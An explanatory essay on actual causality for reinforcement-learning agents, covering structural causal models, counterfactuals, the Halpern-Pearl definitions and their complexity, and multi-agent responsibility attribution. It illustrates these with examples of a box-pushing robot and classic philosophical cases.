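# Actual causality for reinforcement-learning agents: did this action make a difference to that outcome?

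## Agents, causal models and counterfactuals

Actual causality is the study of what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. It developed in philosophy and law, and its standard examples involve assassins, forest fires and rocks thrown at bottles. More recently, computer scientists have applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The tools come mainly from the computer scientists Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of "what if" questions, and Joseph Halpern, who worked with Pearl on a definition of cause based on that mathematics.

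Questions about actual causality can be very small. Suppose a robot standing next to a box in a corridor pushes, and a moment later the box is one cell further along. We can ask whether that push caused the box to be where it is.

This question is easily confused with whether pushes generally move boxes. Philosophers call a general claim of that kind type causation, because it relates one kind of event to another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example "smoking causes lung cancer" and contrasts it with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The claim about David is one of actual causation (some authors say token causation). The general claim doesn't settle the particular one, since David might have got cancer from asbestos. The online essay *Type and Token Causality* makes the same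 point about an agent that pushes a block around a space with obstacles. Every obstacle has a general causal relation to the block, but on any one run only the obstacles that come close to the block affect it.

It is also possible to drift from asking whether the robot's action made a difference to asking what the robot should do next. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a car. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" can be asked before braking. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" makes sense only afterwards. It also takes more to answer, because it asks what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked, given that the driver did brake and there was no accident. They put the two questions on different layers of a hierarchy, named after Pearl, that runs from seeing to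 doing to imagining.

People who work with learning agents have practical reasons to ask whether a past action made a difference to an outcome. If a learned policy chose the doses for a sepsis patient who died, the hospital will want to know whether another dose at some step would have saved the patient. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) addresses questions of this kind. When several agents act together and fail, somebody may have to divide the responsibility. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) starts by finding the actions that were critical to the outcome. Agents can also learn faster by considering how past episodes could have gone differently. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*,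 Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained agents on alternative versions of real episodes and got better results on a box-pushing puzzle than with episodes that a model generated from scratch. A designer who wants to forbid an agent to cause some harm also needs a way to test whether an action causes it.

### The robot, the box and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard model of an agent that acts in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t, the world is in a state S(t) and the agent takes an action A(t). The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent also receives a reward, which may be zero. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along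 it. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but the corridor is short enough to leave γ at 1.

The cells of the corridor are numbered from left to right, starting at 0. The robot starts in cell 1 and the box in cell 2. The robot can push, stay or retreat. A push from the neighbouring cell moves the box one cell to the right, and the robot follows it. Staying changes nothing. Retreating takes the robot one cell to the left, and a push from there doesn't reach the box. The box moves only when the robot pushes it. Cell 3 is marked, and the robot earns a reward of 1 when the box enters it. The robot's policy is to push with probability 1/2, stay with probability 1/4 and retreat with probability 1/4.

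The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy from then on. Each determines the other through the Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summing over actions a

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. With one step left, pushing is worth 1 and the other two actions are worth 0, so V is 1/2. With two steps left, pushing is still worth 1 and retreating is still worth 0, but staying is now worth 1/2 because the robot has another step, in which it pushes half the time. So V = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/8.

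The robot needs these numbers to choose an action. Pushing beats the robot's average behaviour by 3/8, a gap called the advantage. But Q and V are averages over possible futures, so neither formula includes the actual result once the robot has pushed and the box has moved.

### Structural causal models

Pearl's structural causal models (SCMs) have four parts in the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the chance in the model comes from the background variables, so many authors call them noise. Halpern calls one full setting of the noise a context. In a given context nothing is random, and if no variable depends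 on itself through a loop, the functions give each inside variable exactly one value, which you can find by working through the variables in order, causes before effects.

In each equation, the variables on the right determine the one on the left. If X = U + Y and U is 2, setting Y to 3 makes X equal to 5, but forcing X to be 10 does not change Y. Forcing a variable to take a value is called an intervention. It replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, an intervention that makes the robot stay replaces the rule by which its policy picks an action with the constant "stay".

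As a result, nothing before the action changes. We don't have to ask what would have made the robot stay, such as a flat battery, and then trace that cause's other effects. The philosopher David Lewis's influential 1973 theory of causation has the same restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis ruled out counterfactuals that reason backwards from an event to its causes, and held the past fixed until about the moment of the change. The idea behind his theory was that "[w]e think of a cause as something that makes a difference".

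The same question about an action's outcome can have three different answers, depending on whether the action is seen, done or imagined. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example from football. A player shoots if and only if the player is close to the goal and fit. A shot scores if and only if the player is close and fit and the goalkeeper is not fit. The player and the goalkeeper are each fit with probability 1/2, and a coach in the stands can see where the player is but not who is fit. How likely is a goal from a shot at close range?

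- If the coach sees the player shoot, the player must be fit, and only the keeper's condition is in doubt. The chance is 1/2.
- If the coach orders the shot, the order carries no news about the player's fitness. The chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- If the player was close and did not shoot, the player must have been unfit. Had the player shot, the chance of a goal would have been 0.

The last answer comes from Pearl's general procedure for counterfactuals, which has three steps. The first, called abduction, is to infer the noise from what was observed. Here there was no shot, so the player was unfit. The second is to change the action by replacing the player's rule with a shot. The third is to recompute everything downstream of the action, using the inferred noise. The result is that an unfit player shoots and there is no goal.

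The procedure works because the noise carries over from the real world to the imagined one. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a game of chance. To say what would have happened after a different move, we need to know whether the die roll would have been the same. In an SCM, it always would be. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, object that this is true only by stipulation, and they build a more general theory in which the two worlds can share all, some or none of their chance events. The stipulation still seems right for questions about an agent's past actions, because someone who asks whether this push mattered wants to hold the chance events in this run fixed.

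### Writing a decision process as a causal model

To apply the three steps to an agent, rewrite its MDP as an SCM. Lally and colleagues use these equations for the states and actions:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t))

A(t) = π(S(t))

U(t) is the noise at step t, and f is a deterministic function. If the policy is random, as the robot's is, its equation also has a noise term. Buesing and colleagues show that this rewriting is always possible, even for an agent that sees only part of the state.

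Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a push now moves the box with probability 0.8 and otherwise the wheels spin. Let U(t) be a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and let f move the box when the robot pushes from the neighbouring cell and U(t) is below 0.8. If U(t) is drawn anew at every step, the model reproduces the MDP's probabilities. Once all the noise terms are fixed, including those of the policy, only one trajectory is possible. Triantafyllou and colleagues compute counterfactual trajectories by keeping the noise of the original run, replacing one action and solving the equations again.

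Suppose the robot pushed on the slippery floor and the box moved to cell 3. To find out what would have happened if the robot had stayed, we first narrow down the noise. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) formalizes this step by keeping only the noise values that reproduce the observed next state, so here U(t) must have been below 0.8. We then replace "push" with "stay" and recompute. Without a push, f leaves the box in cell 2 whatever U(t) was. The box would not have moved, so the outcome depended on the push.

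The transition probabilities alone would have answered that question correctly, because they give the box no chance of moving without a push. They go wrong on a question that looks easier, which is whether the box would have moved if the robot had done exactly what it did, with the same luck. The box did move, so the answer is yes, and the SCM gives this probability 1, while the MDP gives it 0.8. On a run where the wheels spun, the SCM gives 0 and the MDP still gives 0.8. Averaged over many runs, the SCM's answers also come to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and Buesing and colleagues prove that counterfactual answers average out like this in general. So the 0.8 is correct for pushes on this floor taken together, but it is the wrong answer to a question about a particular run whose outcome is known.

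Replaying the same action is a trivial counterfactual, but Schulte and Poupart give a less trivial one. A fit player close to the goal passes instead of shooting, and a moment later the team scores. Before the goal, the best estimate of the probability that the player would have scored by shooting was 1/2, because the keeper might have been fit. The goal shows that the keeper was not fit, so the probability becomes 1. A table of probabilities for what follows a shot leaves out this later evidence about conditions at the time of the decision.

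Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. Schulte and Poupart show that an agent learning from its own experience can use ordinary conditional probabilities to answer "what if I had shot instead of passing?", as long as it ignores how the pass turned out. To take that result into account, the agent also needs the function f and the noise, however many matches it has played, and the same MDP can fit several SCMs that imply different answers about what would have happened.

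What counts as a cause also depends on the modeller's choice of variables. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one. They count this in favour of their approach because it turns a disagreement about causes into one about which model better represents the world, which is how people already argue in court. This seems fair for a robot in a corridor, where the parties can inspect the floor, but it is less reassuring when the only available model was estimated from logs.

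People who agree on the model may still disagree about the cause. According to *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), actual causes cannot simply be read off a causal model. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an action is a cause whenever the outcome would have been different without it, and by this test the robot's push caused the box to reach cell 3. But an action can fail this test and still plainly be a cause. If a second robot had been in the corridor with instructions to push the box if the first one didn't, the box would have reached cell 3 whatever the first robot did, but the first robot's push would still have been what moved it there.

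## Testing whether one action was a cause

The robot's push passed the but-for test, which comes from law, because the box would not have reached cell 3 but for the push. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and, for some other value x′, the outcome would not have happened had X been x′. To test an agent's action, we replay the episode with the same noise but a different action, trying each alternative in turn until the outcome doesn't happen or we run out of alternatives.

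The push passes the test as soon as we replay the episode with "stay". Now suppose that, on a dry floor, the robot stayed and the box was still in cell 2 one step later. Staying was a cause of the box not moving, because pushing would have moved it. Retreating would have made no difference to the box, but the test requires only one alternative that does. If the robot had retreated instead, retreating would have been a cause for the same reason, so whatever the robot does from this position is a cause of where the box is one step later.

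It can be reasonable to say that the robot caused the box to stay where it was. Somebody who sent the robot to clear a doorway will complain that the box is still there. The same claim sounds silly if nobody wanted the box moved. The test gives the same answer in both cases because expectations aren't part of it.

### Preemption

The but-for test also misses causes that hardly anyone would dispute. In the best-known example, which Halpern takes from the philosophers Paul and Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle. Billy's throw also fails, since Suzy's rock was enough.

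Philosophers call this preemption. Lewis's theory can handle some cases of it. According to *Causes and Explanations*, Lewis identified causation with chains of dependence, so one event can cause another through intermediate events, each of which depends on the one before. But in Suzy's case the last step fails, because the shattering doesn't depend on her rock hitting the bottle when Billy's rock would have hit it otherwise.

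Robots get into Suzy's position whenever somebody gives them a backup. Suppose that a backup controller watches the robot's main program and, if the program hasn't pushed by late in the step, drives the wheels forward itself. Let R stand for "the backup is switched on", P for "the main program pushes", B for "the backup pushes" and M for "the box reaches cell 3", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equations are:

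B = R and not P

M = P or B

On this run the backup was on and the main program pushed, so R = 1, P = 1, B = 0 and M = 1. If we set P to 0, B becomes 1 and the box still moves, so the push fails the but-for test. Adding such a backup for reliability ensures that the push will fail the test on every run on which the main program works. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer, 2021) describes a case with the same structure, in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee's nerve fails.

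### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

If we had to argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we would point out that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't. Halpern built the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition on that observation. We may test for dependence while holding other facts fixed, provided they are facts, such as Billy's rock not hitting. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

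- AC1 (occurrence): X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2 (dependence): there is an alternative value x′ and a set W of other variables such that, if we set X to x′ and hold every variable in W at the value it actually had, φ does not happen.
- AC3 (minimality): no smaller part of X = x meets the other two conditions.

X can be one variable or several, so the definition needs a minimality condition. Without it, as Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. The variables in W are the contingency. If W is empty, the dependence condition is the but-for test, so any single variable that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause.

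To apply this to the rocks, the model needs variables for the hits as well as the throws. ST and BT say whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether it shatters:

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Both throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw and the shattering both occurred. If we set ST to 0 and hold BH at its actual value of 0, SH becomes 0 and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is a single event, so it has no smaller part and is minimal. It is therefore a cause. If we set BT to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still hits. Holding other facts fixed can't save the bottle, because we can only hold them at their actual values and Suzy actually threw, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Cancelling both throws would also have saved the bottle, but the pair fails minimality because Suzy's throw passes on its own.

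The same reasoning applies to the robot, where the backup being on corresponds to Billy's throw and the backup's push corresponds to Billy's hit. If we set P to 0 and hold B at 0, the box stays in cell 2, so the main program's push caused the box to reach cell 3. The backup being on was not a cause, because switching it off changes nothing as long as the main program pushes.

Holding B at 0 may look like cheating, because it means supposing that the main program fails and the backup is on but does nothing, which its designer made sure wouldn't happen. Holding a variable at its actual value gives a bad answer in another of Halpern's examples. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there (perhaps to make Bodyguard look good). Victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, Victim dies, so the definition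 counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern concedes that no version of the definition gets this right by itself, and would exclude the scenario with poison but no antidote as too abnormal to count. That seems reasonable here, but the scenario that makes Suzy a cause is peculiar too, because in it Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses.

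### How the versions of 2001 and 2005 differ

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, in the 2001 version of *Causes and Explanations*, also allows contingencies that did not occur. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we may suppose that Billy didn't throw. This creates a problem because we may equally suppose that Suzy didn't throw, and then the outcome depends on Billy's throw.

Halpern and Pearl therefore added a sufficiency condition. If we restore the candidate cause to its actual value and keep the contingency, the outcome must still happen no matter which of the remaining variables we reset to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and we reset BH to its actual value of 0.

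The 2001 definition turned out to be too weak. Hopkins and Pearl (2003) described a prisoner who dies if either A loads B's gun and B shoots, or C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual events, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 version rules this out by requiring that, with A's loading unchanged, the prisoner still die when we apply only part of that contingency. If we change only C's action, so that neither B nor C shoots, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that the stricter version also gives more intuitive results in program verification, where people want to know which part of the code made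 a program violate its specification.

The 2015 version needs no sufficiency condition because it holds variables fixed only at their actual values, so restoring the candidate cause restores what happened. It is also the strictest of the three versions. Halpern proves that any cause, or part of a cause, under it is a cause under the other two, but the converse fails in several of his examples.

| Case | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
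|---|---|---|
| Assassin decides against poisoning the coffee, and Bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Did the antidote cause Victim to survive? | Yes | Only jointly with Assassin's decision |
| A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and nobody votes for C. Did a vote for B cause A's victory? | Yes | No |
| An engineer switches a train to the right-hand track. Both tracks are clear and they rejoin further on. Did the switch cause the train to arrive? | Yes | No |
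| Lightning and a dropped match each start a fire that would have burnt down the forest. Did the lightning cause it to burn down? | Yes | Only jointly with the match |

The train example matters for robots, which often choose between routes to the same place. The answers in the table come from a model with variables for whether each track is blocked. If the model instead has variables for which track the train took, the switch becomes a cause of the arrival under all three versions, because the train does not arrive when we set the switch to the left and hold fixed that the train did not go left. So whether a robot's turn to the right caused it to reach its charging station can depend on which variables we use to describe the map.

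### When two actions were each enough

The forest fire is a case of overdetermination, in which two events each suffice for the outcome and neither takes effect before the other. Suppose two robots push the box at the same moment, and either could have moved it alone. If we cancel the left robot's push, the right robot still moves the box. Holding facts fixed doesn't help, because the relevant fact is that the right robot pushed. The box stays put only if we cancel both pushes, so under the 2015 version the two pushes together are the cause and each is a part of it.

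If the box is too heavy for either robot to move alone, each push is a but-for cause and so a cause in its own right. Under the older versions, each push is a cause whether the box is light or heavy. Halpern sees it as an advantage of the 2015 version that it distinguishes the two situations, and suggests that what we call causes in everyday speech are often parts of causes in this technical sense. Fischer does not accept the joint cause as a legitimate treatment of overdetermination.

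The difference matters when several parties contribute to a harm. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the 2015 version counts the two companies as a cause only jointly. If it takes 80, that version counts A alone as a cause, because A's 100 kilograms would have killed the fish without B's 60, but B's 60 would not have killed them without A's 100. Under the older versions, whether B is also a cause depends on whether A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, which seems a strange basis for B's liability. Halpern thinks degrees of responsibility and blame handle this case better than a yes-or-no answer.

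Adding detail to a model can also turn part of a cause into a cause. For example, a modeller can add separate variables for "only the left robot pushed", "only the right robot pushed" and "both pushed". Both robots pushed, so we may hold "only the right robot pushed" at false. If we then cancel the left robot's push, all three variables are false and the box doesn't move, so the left robot's push is a cause by itself. The same argument shows that the right robot's push is also a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a virtue, arguing that somebody who includes such variables must care how the box came to move.

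But if the model includes only the variable for "only the right robot pushed", the left robot's push is the sole cause and the right robot's push isn't part of any cause. Halpern defends this result too. It is harder to accept if the variables come from a log file and one of the two manufacturers designed its format, because that manufacturer's choices could affect which robot counts as a cause.

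### One alternative is enough

The dependence condition is met if at least one alternative action would have changed the outcome with some set of facts held fixed. It doesn't matter how many other combinations of action and fixed facts fail, or how unlikely the agent was to take that alternative. This causes few problems in a corridor with three actions. But a robot arm can move in thousands of ways at any moment, and if just one of them would have knocked over a cup, then whatever the arm did instead counts as a cause of the cup still standing.

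In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with using actual causality in reinforcement learning. When a robot pushes a block across a table, every object in the room counts as a cause of the block's movement, because any of them could have been in its way.

When an agent has many options, its action can easily count as a cause, so a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If an action was not a cause, then no other action available to the agent at that moment would have changed the outcome, even with any of the other events held fixed as they happened.

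### Why there is no agreed definition

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and settles for showing that it is useful, mostly by testing it on examples. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variations on Pearl's approach and argues that examples alone can't bring about a consensus. Beckers returns to the older idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Beckers combines six precise definitions of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" to get twelve new definitions of causation, and recommends one of them.

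Others doubt that counterfactuals are the right place to start. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther argue that counterfactual theories have moved further from their core idea with each new counterexample, and they offer a rival analysis that they think fits our judgements better. Park and colleagues object that "would the outcome still have happened if the action had been different?" and "what caused the outcome?" are different questions. They argue that inferring a cause from what was observed on one occasion requires assumptions about how observations relate to interventions, and that the long failure to agree on a definition of actual causality suggests that the assumptions built into SCMs are not enough.

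The same failure is also what one would expect if "cause" covers several concepts. Fischer argues that it covers at least three, and that each has its use for somebody who wants to prevent the outcome:

- A total cause is a but-for cause. Prevent it and you prevent the outcome. The robot's push is a total cause when there is no backup.
- A path-changing cause meets the dependence condition of the 2015 version. If it isn't also a total cause, preventing it only makes the outcome come about by another route, which you then have to block as well. With a backup controller, you must stop the main program's push and disable the backup too.
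- A contributing cause meets a condition close to the 2005 version. It includes the pushes of two robots that could each have moved the box alone. To keep the box where it is, you have to stop each of them separately.

Every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) surveys the main philosophical theories and similarly concludes that none of them gives a complete analysis of causation, but that some help to distinguish several useful concepts of cause.

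Pluralism lets people who work with agents use the concept of causation that fits their question, without first settling which one is real causation. An engineer who wants to know whether a different action would have prevented an accident needs total causes. An investigator who wants to know which controller actually moved the box needs path-changing causes. But pluralism doesn't solve the poisoned coffee case or the problem of permissiveness, because both arise within a single concept.

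### What it costs to check

The but-for test takes little compute if a simulator can replay the noise. With ten possible actions, it takes at most nine replays. The HP definition takes more compute because we also have to search over contingencies. With n variables that we might hold fixed, there are 2ⁿ sets to try.

Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right supporting information. Here that information is the alternative action and the set of facts to hold fixed, and one run of the model checks the answer. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in NP, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

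If the candidate cause consists of several events, the test must also check that it is minimal. A "no" answer to this question has a short proof, namely a smaller cause. The combined problem is complete for the class D₁ᴾ, which contains problems that combine a question whose "yes" answers have short proofs with one whose "no" answers do. A standard example is deciding whether the largest group of mutual acquaintances at a party has exactly k members, which requires showing that there is a group of k and that there is none larger.

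The older versions are generally harder to check because of their sufficiency condition. Even after finding the right contingency, you have to confirm that the outcome still occurs under every way of resetting the other variables. This makes checking the 2001 version Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, although it is only NP-complete if every variable has just two values. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that checking the 2005 version is complete for D₂ᴾ, the counterpart of D₁ᴾ one level up. When the candidate cause is a single event, checking the 2005 version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with two-valued variables.

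The search for variables to hold fixed is somewhat smaller in a decision process. If we change an action but hold the whole state fixed at some moment between that action and the outcome, everything from that moment on happens as it did before, including the outcome. Holding a whole state therefore can't show that the action made a difference, so the only variables worth holding are later actions, or parts of a state if the model splits states up. With 40 later actions, there are still 2⁴⁰ sets of actions to consider, or about a trillion.

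### Listing every cause

To divide up responsibility for an outcome, we need to find all its causes, not just test one candidate. Earlier exact methods returned a single smallest cause or came without a guarantee. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first procedure that provably lists every cause under the 2015 version and nothing else. The procedure, TrAC, works backwards from the absence of the outcome.

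In the rock example, TrAC begins with an intact bottle, which requires that neither rock hit it. TrAC traces this requirement back through the equations and records every compatible combination of values. It then generates sets of variables to intervene on, starting with the shattering and replacing variables with their direct causes to get the two hits, then combinations of hits and throws. It splits each set in every possible way into a candidate cause and facts to hold fixed. A split passes if a recorded combination matches both the noise of the actual run and the facts held fixed. Because the record covers all values of the candidate cause, TrAC does not need to try the alternatives one by one. Finally, it deletes every candidate that contains a smaller one.

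No single variable passes, as expected from the but-for test. Four pairs pass if we set both members to 0, each combining Suzy's throw or hit with Billy's throw or hit. Two of these pairs include Billy's hit, which was already 0 on the actual run, so it counts as a fact held fixed. So Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit are each a cause on their own, and minimality removes the pairs because each contains one of these causes.

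In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables upstream of the outcome, because each variable can belong to the candidate cause, be held fixed or be left alone. Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models of 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables, linked by "and" and "or" with some inputs negated. It finished on every model using a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and was typically more than ten times faster than a brute-force search. In the larger models, shortcuts that don't affect the result let it skip between 73% and over 97% of the sets, depending on how densely the variables were connected. Methods that look for only one cause were faster because they have less to compute.

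TrAC ran out of memory with 16 variables. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory makes room for only about one more. Recording the robot's position, the box's position and the action at each step uses 15 variables in just five steps, and positions in a corridor have more than two values, so they add even more combinations. TrAC also needs the exact equations of the model, which few people have for a robot outside a simulator.

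For a longer trajectory, we can limit the search to small sets of variables. With 200 variables upstream of the outcome and sets of at most two, there are about 60,000 checks, which a computer can do easily if the equations are simple enough to store the combinations compactly. Sets of two are enough to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, but they are not enough for a robot that keeps pushing until the box is in cell 3 and then waits. Suppose its push at step 1 succeeded, and we ask why the box was in cell 3 after step 10. If the robot had waited at step 1, it would have pushed at step 2, or if that failed, at step 3, and so on. Its later actions are nine backups, and the push at step 1 counts as a cause only if we hold all nine at "wait".

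## When later actions respond to earlier ones

If the robot that keeps pushing until the box has moved skips one push, a later push can move the box instead. Such cases are common in trajectories. A policy chooses actions according to what the agent observes, so changing one action can change every later one, and other agents may respond to the change as well. The story of Suzy and Billy is simpler because Billy throws regardless of what Suzy does.

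To test whether an early action caused an outcome, we have to decide how to treat the later actions. The but-for test lets every agent respond according to its policy, while the HP definition also lets us keep some later actions fixed as they actually happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that either approach can give the wrong answer, and they propose a third.

They work with decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, which are MDPs with several agents that each see only part of the state. Each agent's information state contains everything the agent uses to choose its next action, such as its latest observation and whatever it remembers. For the robot in the corridor, the information state could be just the positions of the robot and the box.

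### An assassin with a second chance

Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

Cancelling the first poisoning doesn't save the victim, because the assassin then finds clean water at the second chance and poisons that. To save the victim, we have to set both actions to "don't poison". Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the but-for test to sets of actions as well as single ones, so poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time are together a but-for cause of the death. But it is odd to say that leaving the water alone the second time helped to kill the victim.

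The HP definition does better because it counts the first poisoning as a cause by itself. If we hold the second action at "don't poison", which is what the assassin actually did, the death depends on the first action. The same reasoning showed that the main program's push was a cause when a backup controller was standing by.

According to Triantafyllou and colleagues, the but-for test mishandles the second action. At the second chance, we only have to prevent something the assassin would have done on finding clean water, not something the assassin actually did. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a requirement called Counterfactual Eligibility, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that moment is the same in the actual and counterfactual runs. At the second chance, the assassin saw poisoned water in the actual run but sees clean water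 in the counterfactual one, so the second action is not eligible.

### A bodyguard who could not win

In their other story, a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and can put it in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons one of the two drinks. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison, so the assassin's policy is to poison the drink without it. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

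The but-for test gives a sensible answer here. If the assassin had poisoned the water, the antidote would have worked, so poisoning the wine was a cause of the death. If the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died, so the bodyguard's choice was not a cause.

The HP definition gives the same result for the assassin. But it also lets us move the antidote to the wine while holding the assassin's action at "poison the wine". The victim then survives, so protecting the water counts as an actual cause of the death.

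Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, but the HP test holds the assassin's action fixed while removing the reason for it. They attribute the problem to the definition's minimality condition, which applies to the cause but not to the contingency. The test of the bodyguard's choice involves both the bodyguard's action and the assassin's, although changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

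Their second requirement, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, rules this out. A witness is the contingency and the alternative actions that together show the dependence. The actions in the cause and the contingency, taken together, must not contain a smaller combination that also works.

### Splitting a but-for cause

The 2022 definition meets both requirements by starting with a but-for cause and dividing it into two parts:

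1. Find a minimal set of actions that the agents could have changed to prevent the outcome.
2. Replay the episode with those changes and the same noise.
3. For each action in the set, compare the agent's information state in the replay with its information state in the actual run. If they are the same, the action is part of the cause. If they differ, it is part of the contingency.

In the assassin's case, the minimal set contains both actions. The assassin has the same information in both runs at the first chance but not at the second, so the first poisoning is the cause and leaving the water alone is the contingency. In the bodyguard's case, the assassin's action is a minimal set by itself, and the assassin has the same information in both runs, so poisoning the wine is the cause. The bodyguard's action isn't in any minimal set, so it is neither a cause nor a contingency.

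The definition also handles the persistent robot. Suppose the floor is dry, the robot can only push or wait, and the box is in cell 3 after ten steps. To keep the box in cell 2, we have to set all ten actions to "wait". The robot sees the same thing at step 1 in both runs, but at the other nine steps of the altered run it sees the box in cell 2 rather than cell 3. The first push is therefore the cause, and the nine waits are the contingency.

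This definition, unlike the 2015 HP one, allows contingencies that didn't happen. Triantafyllou and colleagues think faithfulness to the actual events matters for causes but not for contingencies. If the HP definition also required the same information for every action it holds fixed, it would find no cause in the assassin's case, because we could no longer hold the second action fixed.

A weakness of the definition is that its results depend on how the modeller describes an agent's memory. If a robot's information state includes a record of all its past actions, then changing one action changes its information state at every later step. No two of the robot's actions can then be part of the same cause, even if its policy never uses the record. The problem could be worse for a neural network whose memory is a long list of numbers, since almost any earlier change will alter some of them slightly.

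### What a defender of the HP definition can reply

Halpern handled the poisoned coffee case by excluding scenarios that are too abnormal. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for the bodyguard. The victim survives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, which is less normal than what happened because the assassin watches the bodyguard and wants to kill. If we exclude every such scenario, the bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause, but neither is the assassin's, and the death has no cause under any of the three versions of the HP definition.

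A defender can reply that this result depends on the assassin having to poison something. Suppose we add the option of poisoning nothing and count it as more normal than murder. The victim would have lived if the assassin had poisoned nothing, and that scenario is more normal than what happened, so the poisoning is a cause again. Testing the bodyguard's choice still requires a scenario in which the assassin poisons the protected drink, so that test stays excluded. This gives the verdict that Triantafyllou and colleagues want, but only if "normal" refers to how people should behave. If it refers to what this assassin usually does, poisoning nothing is abnormal too.

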